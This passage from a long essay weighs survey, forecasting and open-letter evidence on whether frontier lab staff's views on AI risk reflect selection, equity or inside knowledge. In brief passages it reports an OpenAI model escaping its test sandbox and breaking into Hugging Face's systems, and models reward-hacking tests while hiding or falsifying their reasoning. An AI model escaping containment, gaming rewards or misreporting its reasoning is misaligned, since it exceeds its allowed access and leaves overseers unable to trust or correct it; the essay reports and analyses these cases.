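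The London team instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. The researchers sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6 per cent of answers), followed by misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent). Only 3.4 per cent of answers concerned existential risk. The team presents this result as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives.

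This result is compatible with a median extinction risk of 5 per cent. A researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a near certainty of fake news at the next election could reasonably name fake news as her main worry. The figure also depends on how the team divided the categories. It counted "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" separately from existential risk. Adding all five gives 12 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. Adding up the various kinds of misuse and overuse in the same way gives nearly 25 per cent, so worries about how people use AI are still much more common.

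AI Impacts argues that rough guesses are worth asking for because even unreliable estimates are enough to show that some people working in AI worry about extinction. People had often assumed that none did, which, if true, would be a good reason for the public to relax. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not anyone writes it down. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are inconsistent and that nobody should rely on the exact numbers.

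People who worry about extinction may also have been more likely to take part. However, the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. AI Impacts calculates that if the 5 per cent who dropped out were all less worried than those who finished, the true median would be the answer now at the 47.5th percentile, which is still 5 per cent. The median was also 5 per cent among people who had given the subject little or no thought, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of passion for it. But the calculation covers only people who began the survey, and about 85 per cent of those contacted never replied.

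Critics also wonder whether people who write "5 per cent" mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to an ordinary percentage question. A reduction that large would turn 5 per cent into about one in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the risk was minuscule and felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave answers above 10 per cent, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. As far as AI Impacts knows, nobody has replicated the effect.

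The reply deals well with the idea that 5 per cent is just a rounding error, but the 2023 survey contains evidence that wording matters. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a median of 10 per cent, twice the median of those asked the general question. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, and the same thing happened in 2022. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

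The greater danger with a probability question is that it could hide a difference between industry and academic researchers. If it raises everyone's estimate by the same amount, the difference is unaffected. But suppose researchers who think a risk is "unlikely, but worth taking seriously" tend to write 5 per cent, whatever they would say after longer thought. Company researchers who would settle on 0.5 per cent might then give the same answer as academics who would settle on 5 per cent. So if the critics are right about probability questions, the equal medians are weaker evidence that the two groups agree.

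### Trust in companies

Pew Research Center asked experts how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among those at colleges or universities, 60 per cent had little or none, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Pew also put many of the same questions to a representative sample of 5,410 American adults, so we can see which group of experts is closer to the public.

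| Answer | US public | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 60% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 56% | 48% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 55% | 63% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 45% | 54% |
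| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 75% | 80% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 61% | 50% |

About 670 of the experts worked at universities and 210 at companies. If both groups were random samples, the margin of error for the difference between them would be 7 or 8 percentage points on most of these questions. The 21-point difference in confidence in companies is far too large to be due to chance. The differences over regulation, the future of the country and excitement are 8 or 9 points, close to the margin, and the 5-point difference over personal benefit is well within it. The real uncertainty is larger, since the experts chose whether to reply and Pew Research Center did not weight their answers to match any wider population.

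University and company experts are both far more positive than the public about whether AI will be good for the country, and the difference between the two groups is small by comparison. But university experts distrust AI companies almost exactly as much as the public does, while company experts are more trusting. Expertise in AI evidently does not by itself make people trust the companies that build it.

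Company experts may trust AI companies more than academics do for several reasons. Researchers who distrust companies may prefer to stay at universities, which would be entry selection. People at companies may also have seen their colleagues take care over a product, or may simply dislike thinking badly of them. Equity could contribute, although the question was about US companies in general, not the respondent's employer. Academics also have grievances, because companies can afford computing power that universities can't. Some respondents to the London team's question about their main worry complained of this. But the public has no such grievance and is just as distrustful, so academic rivalry is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

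The difference between company and academic experts in Pew Research Center's survey may also reflect other differences between the two groups. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, a much larger difference than the one between sectors. If a larger share of the company experts were men, that alone would make them look more optimistic. Differences in age or research field could have a similar effect. A fair test of the sector's effect would compare company and academic experts of the same gender, age and field.

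O'Donovan and colleagues also compared sectors, with mixed results. Researchers at firms were more likely than those in other sectors to think that the public is too anxious about AI's risks. Like the Pew result, this suggests that people in industry find criticism of AI excessive. But researchers in different sectors were about equally likely to say that most people don't understand the potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

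In the survey, 47 per cent of academics and 43 per cent of industry researchers said that AI companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. The difference is not statistically significant. Such a rule would be expensive for most companies that build large models, so if financial interest strongly shaped industry researchers' views in general, they ought to have supported it noticeably less than academics did.

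When O'Donovan and colleagues asked people for their single greatest worry, 7 per cent of researchers at firms named hype, compared with 4 per cent of those elsewhere. Researchers at firms also named jobs slightly more often (9 per cent compared with 7). Hardly any of them named the environment, compared with 2 per cent of university researchers. The team compared the sectors on many categories, so a few small differences would appear by chance, and the difference over jobs could easily be one of them. The differences over hype and the environment were more clearly significant.

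The result for hype does not suggest a workforce eager to promote its employers, since someone whose wealth depended on excitement about AI would have little reason to name exaggerated claims as her greatest concern. The result may also reflect who these respondents were. Across the whole survey, 10 per cent of those who did not think artificial general intelligence was inevitable worried most about hype, compared with 2 per cent of those who did. Industry respondents may therefore have included many sceptics, whom most people would not expect to find at a frontier lab.

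### Fourteen people in industry

Field's survey suggests that industry professionals worry less than academics about catastrophic risks from AI. Experts rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating for "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" was 3.57 among industry professionals, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers. Industry professionals also agreed slightly less than academics that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (3.71 versus 3.95).

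The industry group was tiny, though. Many of the 111 participants stopped before the end, and the published averages are consistent with only 14 industry professionals and 55 academics. One more or one fewer strong opinion among the 14 would noticeably change the industry average. The groups' 0.30 difference on whether risks are overstated is smaller than its standard error, so it is not evidence of a difference in the wider population.

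On other statements, the industry group looked at least as careful as the academics. It disagreed more firmly that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time" (an average of 1.86, against 2.29) and was slightly less inclined to think that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly (2.71 against 2.93). With so few people, these differences are no more reliable than the ones in the opposite direction.

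Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, defined in the survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Most safety researchers preferred "eventually, but not soon". Industry professionals' opinions varied more. The paper gives the number who wanted rapid development as 36, which must be a percentage and would mean five people.

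The much larger difference is between safety researchers and everyone else. Field sorted people by their kind of work, so this is not a difference between industry and its critics. A safety researcher employed by Anthropic would be grouped with the safety researchers, not with industry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so they may not represent those who work at labs. Still, the difference shows how much one employer's staff could disagree. If a lab employs both product engineers and safety researchers, its average view might describe neither group.

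Safety researchers in this small sample were the most worried group and also the most likely to think that existing machine-learning methods could produce artificial general intelligence. Their average on that question was 3.57, compared with 2.29 in industry and 2.40 among academics.

### How few of them work at frontier labs

None of these surveys gives separate results for frontier lab employees. Pew Research Center drew its experts from conferences that included the AI in Finance Summit New York and the NLP Summit Healthcare as well as the main academic meetings. Only 21 per cent of these experts worked for companies, and they could be data scientists at banks or founders of medical start-ups. In the London survey, 23 per cent of respondents worked in industry or the public sector.

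The samples include so few lab employees that their views could be almost anything without much affecting the totals. Suppose that 20 of the roughly 213 company experts in the Pew sample worked at frontier labs. The published figure of 39 per cent lacking confidence in companies could result if only two of the 20 lacked confidence, along with 42 per cent of the other company experts. It could also result if 12 of the 20 did, which would make them as distrustful as academics, along with 37 per cent of the others.

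The academic groups are mixed too. Of the experts Pew Research Center surveyed, 40 per cent were current students, and some of them will go on to work at frontier labs. If people who join labs already think differently as students, counting them as academics in these surveys makes the difference between the sectors look smaller than it would if they were counted separately.

Company researchers may also be more or less willing than academics to answer questions about AI risk. Suppose that half the researchers in each sector are seriously worried about extinction, and that 15 per cent of academics reply, worried or not. At companies, 10 per cent of the worried and 20 per cent of the unworried reply, perhaps because worried employees fear how their employer would react. Both sectors then have a response rate of 15 per cent, but 50 per cent of the academics who reply are worried, compared with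 only 33 per cent of the company researchers. If worried company researchers were instead more likely to reply than unworried ones, the survey could hide a real difference between the sectors. AI Impacts found that women and people who had studied in Asia replied less often than others, but response rates for each group cannot show whether worried researchers were less likely to reply.

None of the four surveys publishes results by how much equity people held, either. A question about shares would have to distinguish an engineer with most of her wealth in one private lab from a bank employee with a few shares in her employer. Without that information, a difference between sectors cannot show whether people with more money at stake hold different views.

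The three larger surveys also finished before lab equity reached its recent value. The last closed in October 2024, about two years before Anthropic's stock market listing. If a financial stake changes what people believe, the effect at the labs could be much larger now. AI has also improved so much since 2024 that researchers in both sectors may have changed their minds about the risks for reasons unrelated to money.

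In 2023 and 2024, company researchers clearly had more confidence in companies than academics did, and they were more inclined to think the public worried too much. They were probably also a little more optimistic about AI's benefits. The two groups showed no visible difference in their typical estimate of extinction risk or in their support for requiring permission to use training data. This pattern is what one would expect if the groups differed mainly in how much they trusted the people building the technology. It fits poorly with the idea that working in industry makes people complacent about every danger.

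It also suggests that company experts are a better comparison group than academics for any survey of frontier lab staff. If 20 per cent of lab employees lacked confidence in companies, they would differ from the academics in the Pew sample by 40 points, but from the company experts by only 19. The other 21 points would be hard to attribute to the labs' enormous share grants, because that gap already exists between universities and ordinary companies, where few people stand to gain or lose millions of dollars on frontier AI.

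## Whether belief in fast progress reflects knowledge or bias

Predictions about how fast AI will progress are easier to check than estimates of extinction risk, because many of them come with a date. Nobody can yet check whether 5 per cent was a good estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Lab employees may expect fast progress because they know more than outsiders. They use new models before release and know what their company plans to train next. This inside knowledge comes from working at a lab, so it is an alternative to both selection and equity as an explanation.

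Suppose a lab's staff predict that AI will score 80 per cent on a difficult test by the end of the year, while outsiders predict 50. If the score is 78, the staff may well have known something the outsiders didn't. If it is 52, wishful thinking is more likely, whether it came from their shares or from enthusiasm they had before they joined.

An accurate prediction would count against bias, but it would not rule out selection. Some people noticed years ago how reliably models improved with more computing power, and joined labs for that reason. They could have predicted 80 without any inside information.

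### Who was right about 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were almost the only people who overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months.

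Some forecasts were far too low. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July. Most forecasters did well on the economy as a whole. They expected no large effect on employment or output by now, and Todd finds none.

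AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their 2016 predictions for 32 milestones with what had happened by around 2022, and judged them about right overall. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether this shift was a response to evidence or reflected an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2016 date was 45 years away, so the habit can't explain both dates. These medians combine all respondents, so they don't show whether industry researchers expected human-level AI sooner than academics.

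People could forecast well in this period without working at a lab. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Around the start of 2025, their median forecast for the year-end FrontierMath score was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. But they underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

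Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Over one year, at least, their forecasts were about as accurate as those of forecasters who expected such machines later.

The scenario *AI 2027* was more aggressive than most forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote it after leaving OpenAI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, a predicted year of progress takes a little over 18 months, which is within the range of error in Todd's rule for company leaders. So people who don't currently work at a lab can hold views about the speed of progress very similar to those of company leaders, and make similar mistakes,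 although Kokotajlo may have formed some of his views at OpenAI.

### Industry and academic forecasters

Todd treats AI experts as one group. A better comparison of sectors comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has surveyed roughly monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which 339 experts answered at least in part. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

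The table gives some of the panel's median forecasts. The two about software tasks come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the other two from the 2025 surveys. The length of a software task is the time a human expert would need to complete it.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
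| When AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of US sales of new drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

AI progress nearly reached the forecasts in the first row before the survey closed. On 8 May 2026, with three days left, the research organisation METR reported that an Anthropic model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80 per cent success. In the same survey, the institute repeated a 2025 question about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Outsiders have therefore moved towards the faster view that lab leaders already held.

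Industry experts did not stand out in the 2025 surveys, as they should have if working in industry made people expect faster progress. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on 68 forecasts. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. They conclude that the results cast doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees are more optimistic about fast gains in capabilities.

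This is the best evidence so far against a large difference in views on the speed of AI progress, but the 408 comparisons may make it look stronger than it is, because many of the 68 forecasts are different dates or percentiles for the same 14 questions. With 76 people in each group, a standard test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference about as large as the one between experts and the public over AI at work, where the median expert thought that AI would assist with 18 per cent of US work hours by 2030 and the median member of the public thought 10 per cent. The test would often miss smaller differences.

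Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If the researchers compared just those 20 with the computer scientists, a difference would have to be about 50 per cent larger to be equally detectable. Staff at top labs were also less likely to respond, making up 18 per cent of the people invited but 8 per cent of those who took part. Murphy and colleagues gave the lab staff's answers extra weight to compensate, and the main results barely changed. But weighting can't recover the opinions of people who never replied, who may include some of those with the most confidential information.

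Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the groups' accuracy as the panel's questions resolve, which will allow a more direct test. If industry experts prove more accurate than academics, especially about the companies' own models, that would favour inside knowledge as the explanation. An earlier tournament gives little reason to expect a large advantage for experts in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022, using 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did equally well overall, and both groups significantly underestimated AI progress.

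### Leaders and staff

Todd found company leaders slightly too optimistic, but their views are a poor guide to their staff's. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Murphy and colleagues asked their expert panel about a similar "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and reduces years of research to days or weeks. On average, the experts expected only 23 per cent of the panel to say, at the end of 2030, that this scenario best described progress.

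A chief executive who predicts fast progress is also talking to investors, possible recruits and governments. He might privately expect slower progress, which would be a reporting gap between what he says and what he believes. An engineer answering the panel's questions has little to gain from exaggerating, because her answers will hardly affect the share price.

The panel also awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honesty. One common rule gives a forecaster a penalty equal to the square of her error, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes an event is 70 per cent likely and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90 per cent, it rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. The rule discourages her from saying things she doesn't believe, but it can't correct a sincere belief that her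 shares have distorted. Under these conditions, lab staff's forecasts still seem to resemble academics' so far. If that holds, some of the confidence that appears to be shared across the companies may be held only by their leaders.

There is also some disagreement about how accurate leaders' predictions have been. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, marks only one of its five settled predictions as correct. The misses include Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Amodei's, made in 2025, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. The site counts a prediction as wrong if it misses its deadline, while Todd treats one that comes true a few months late as nearly right. Five predictions, picked because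 they were high-profile, are too few to settle much. Todd's approach is better for judging whether leaders have a sense of where the technology is going, though anyone planning around their dates would find the site's more useful.

### Right for other reasons

A biased forecaster can be right by luck, and one lucky guess can make many forecasts come true. For example, a founder who has no inside information but wants fast progress might predict that everything in AI will go twice as fast as past trends suggest. If progress does speed up that much, he'll be right about mathematics, coding and revenue at once. Because all three successes come from the same acceleration, they are much weaker evidence of knowledge than three independent ones would be.

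Real knowledge should help people distinguish what will go fast from what won't. In a possible example from mathematics, the chief executive of Google DeepMind said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. He expected it to take a year or a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published a solution in September 2026, about 20 months after he spoke. He was wrong about the company but only slightly too early. Because he was talking about a specific project, inside knowledge is a more plausible explanation than general enthusiasm.

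According to Murphy and colleagues, experts who thought that AI would probably solve such a problem by 2040 cited his remark more often than any other reason. Sceptical experts mostly didn't mention it, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One preferred the opinion of the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Those who dismissed the remark because of who made it ignored good information. AI researchers in general were much further off, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind in a December 2024 survey that Todd cites.

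Labs also help bring about what they predict. Epoch AI notes that many of them train their models specifically to do well on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and that some people's job is to raise the score. A leader who makes a bold forecast may attract investment, spend it on computing power and so make the forecast come true. An engineer whose shares have made her overconfident will have a record that looks excellent if she and her equally overconfident colleagues work hard enough to meet their target. Lab employees do have real knowledge of their own plans, like a builder who says when a house will be ready, but forecasts based on those plans are a poor test of how well they judge evidence. Their predictions about rival companies or the public's reaction would be a better test.

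### Why a good record on speed does not carry over to safety

Suppose one employee puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 5 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, someone who had trusted them equally should raise the chance that the first was right from 50 to only about 54 per cent, because the first had given that outcome a 95 per cent chance and the second 80 per cent. If the catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts. By contrast, a single year was enough to show that most forecasts of FrontierMath scores were far too low.

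Some narrower questions about danger resolve sooner. The forecasters whom Epoch AI scored gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. One miss proves little, since events with a 30 per cent chance often happen. But these forecasters underestimated a specific danger even though they were unusually worried about AI and almost exactly right about scores on the FrontierMath test. Many of them doubted that models would soon give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves to future results the question of whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk.

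The two kinds of judgement also need different evidence. A researcher can often estimate how capable the next model will be from the results of smaller training runs, and she finds out within months if she was wrong. To judge safety, she must predict whether safeguards will hold in a model that doesn't exist yet, perhaps one that can recognise when someone is testing it. If she is too confident, years may pass before anything goes wrong. If she was right that progress would be fast, she also has less time to find out whether the safeguards work.

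## What lab employees sign, say and resign over

Nobody will be able to check estimates of catastrophic risk for years, but lab employees also act on their opinions by signing letters, talking to reporters and occasionally resigning. Some of these acts cost them a great deal of money and others almost nothing. The difference matters because an employee whose shares had made her less worried might still do those that cost little.

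### The Pacing the Frontier statement

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They added that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Stan (2026) noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to slow down now.

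The list had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 1,171 soon afterwards and, according to the programmer Simon Willison, 1,324 by early August. Dario Amodei and at least four other co-founders of Anthropic signed. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and the start-up Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

Part of the alarm was a response to news. According to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment during an evaluation a week earlier and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

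Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So OpenAI employees who signed it were hardly defying their employer.

Selection explains more easily than equity why people with fortunes riding on AI companies asked for a way to slow AI down, since some of them had joined a lab out of worry about AI. But the statement is only weak evidence against the equity explanation, because signing it put very little of anyone's wealth at risk. If an engineer has $4 million in her lab's shares, a slowdown that cuts the lab's value by a tenth would cost her $400,000. If the statement has a 5 per cent chance of bringing about that slowdown, its expected cost to her is $20,000. If her signature provides a thousandth of the statement's influence, the expected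 cost of signing is $20.

A slowdown that applied to every company might even protect the leading companies from competitors who would otherwise catch up. Huxiu mentions critics who suspected leading companies of trying to change the rules through regulation once they were losing their lead. On that view, an employee who cared only about the value of her shares could have signed too.

The wording also made signing easy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the organisers got so many signatures partly by separating preparation for a slowdown from the slowdown itself. They also wrote of "pacing" development rather than pausing it, and did not spell out the danger of extinction. Mowshowitz thinks this was the right choice. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought the statement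 was too soft because "emerging risks" could mean either this year's security problems or the replacement of humanity.

As a result, people with very different opinions signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an internationally agreed slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, was "not in favor of stopping", and Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. A signature is evidence that someone wants the option to slow AI down, but it is weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

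### Signing rates at three companies

On 28 July, Andrew Trask counted the signatures from three companies and divided each company's count by its number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

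Anthropic's staff signed at five times the rate of Google's, although they probably had the most at stake financially. They held an average of about $44 million each by November, while staff at Google DeepMind hold shares in Alphabet, whose value depends much less on frontier AI. If financial exposure mainly determined who signed, we would expect the opposite order. The true difference in rates may be even larger, because Trask seems to have compared signatories from anywhere in Google, including its cloud business, with a headcount for DeepMind alone.

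Differences in who joins each lab would explain this order well. Anthropic's reputation for caution and its interview question about the stock going to zero should attract more people who want the option to slow down. But employees may also have followed their leaders. Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement and the company endorsed it, while Google had posted nothing from its official account by the following morning, according to Huxiu.

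Meta's staff were in a more awkward position. On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, published a piece arguing that predictions of AI doom and centralised control were themselves more dangerous. His chief scientist for AI signed anyway, and by the end of the first day so had 62 people at Meta. They cannot have signed to please Zuckerberg. The count doesn't give a useful signing rate, because most of Meta's employees have nothing to do with frontier AI.

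Low signing rates are also poor evidence that the other employees disagreed. To sign, someone had to hear about the statement, agree with it and be willing to add her name. Suppose 60 per cent of the staff at each of two labs agree, and half of those who agree would sign if asked. If the organisers reach a third of the staff at the first lab and a ninth at the second, the rates are 10 per cent and 3.3 per cent, almost exactly those of Anthropic and OpenAI, even though opinion at the two labs is the same. Mowshowitz suspects that the organisers concentrated on senior people, because far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people signed.

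Some people were willing to sign only anonymously. In a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, are anonymous, even though the statement was mild and most signatories worked for companies that supported it. They may have worried about their managers, but they could equally have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers online. A list of only the named signatories would have understated how many people agreed.

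Employees have also signed letters that asked more of their own employers. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands for permission to use their models in domestic mass surveillance and in killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Refusing might lose a company business, but one customer matters little to a very large company, so the letter is still weak evidence against an equity effect. If the work would have added $1 billion to the value of a lab worth $850 billion, an employee with $2 million in shares would forgo about $2,400. Most people could accept that loss for a principle, even if their shares had influenced their other opinions.

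### The letter that nearly everyone signed

Far more money was at stake in the best-known letter by lab employees. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Shontell (2023) reported in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that by Monday more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Nearly all the staff soon signed, according to Fortune (2023).

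At the time, employees were waiting to sell shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion. The buyers had not yet sent the money, and Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the offer, was pressing ahead, assuming it could get him back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Shontell also understood that one of OpenAI's investors had helped draft the letter.

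Money was therefore a good reason to sign, but there were many others. An employee who admired Altman or feared losing her job if the company collapsed would also have signed. Someone who cared mainly about safety might have signed because the board had not explained its decision and most of her colleagues were ready to move to Microsoft. Once 500 people had signed, anyone who refused would also have stood out. Ilya Sutskever, who as a board member had helped remove Altman, signed too and said he deeply regretted his part in the removal.

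Because all these motives lead to the same act, a signature is almost no evidence of which one a person had. Suppose an observer initially thinks an employee is equally likely to care mainly about money or mainly about Altman. If 97 per cent of the first kind sign and 93 per cent of the second, her signature raises the chance that she cares mainly about money from 50 to 51 per cent. Better evidence would be whether recent recruits, who had no shares to sell, signed as quickly as people who were about to become rich.

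Even the OpenAI employees' threat to quit was less risky than it sounded, because Microsoft had offered to hire the whole staff. Many did not want to go and were using the threat as leverage. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), citing Business Insider's reporting, describes employees who thought Microsoft was bureaucratic and worried about losing the money from their shares.

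Nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the 2023 letter, while about 3 per cent signed the 2026 statement. In 2023 the staff faced an emergency at a company of 700 people, and the outcome affected all of them within days. By 2026 the company was more than ten times larger, and Trask counted signatures on the day the statement appeared. Given these differences, the gap in signatures does not justify concluding that lab employees care more about money than about safety. The comparison does show how many lab employees may sign when they feel that something important to them is at risk.

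### What staff say in confidence

People who talk to a reporter anonymously can be blunter than people who sign a public statement. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

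The sources gave technical reasons. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and earns a reward for passing tests, so a more capable model also gets better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers used to catch some of this by reading the model's written reasoning. According to the sources, the most advanced models now show less of that reasoning, and some produce a false account instead. Inside information like this could make employees more worried than outsiders, whereas critics of the labs usually have in mind a workplace effect that makes employees less worried.

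Mills's sources also feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought their executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

The article appeared on 24 November, soon after the listing that made many of Anthropic's employees rich on paper. So much alarm at that moment suggests that owning shares doesn't reliably reassure people. But LinkedIn lists roughly 16,000 people at the two companies, and the article drew on only two dozen sources, some of whom worked elsewhere. Contented employees also have less reason to speak to a journalist. The article is therefore good evidence that some people with a great deal of equity are seriously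 alarmed, but we can't infer much from it about how common that alarm is.

Some kinds of alarm might increase the value of a lab's shares, because a model too powerful to release sounds like an impressive product. A participant in the discussion under Carlsmith's post observed that people very often dismiss warnings of extinction as good for business. If such warnings do help business, the equity explanation would predict more alarm among shareholders. But if it explains both calm and alarm, neither is evidence for it. A fairer test is whether employees hold opinions that would clearly cost the company money if it acted on them. Some of Mills's sources, for example, believe that a lab should stop training new models.

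The writer Jasmine Sun told Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that she had asked researchers at frontier labs what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. In these hour-long, off-the-record conversations, almost all said they had no idea. They thought it was a frightening time and that there would not be many jobs left. Sun found this view among libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics.

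Some of these researchers kept building AI because they were optimistic about what it would do for humanity, some because they thought it was coming whatever they did, and some to keep themselves out of a possible "permanent underclass". Sun also met a few influential people who did not care whether humans stay in charge, or would prefer that they didn't, though she does not think this view is common at the labs.

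Even sincere worry about jobs does not count against the equity explanation. If AI replaces millions of office workers, the companies that sell it will probably make a lot of money, so a researcher who expects mass unemployment also has a reason to expect her shares to rise. A worry that her own lab's next model is unsafe to build gives her no such reason. Sun chose her interviewees from among friends, acquaintances and strangers, so the proportions in her sample may not be typical.

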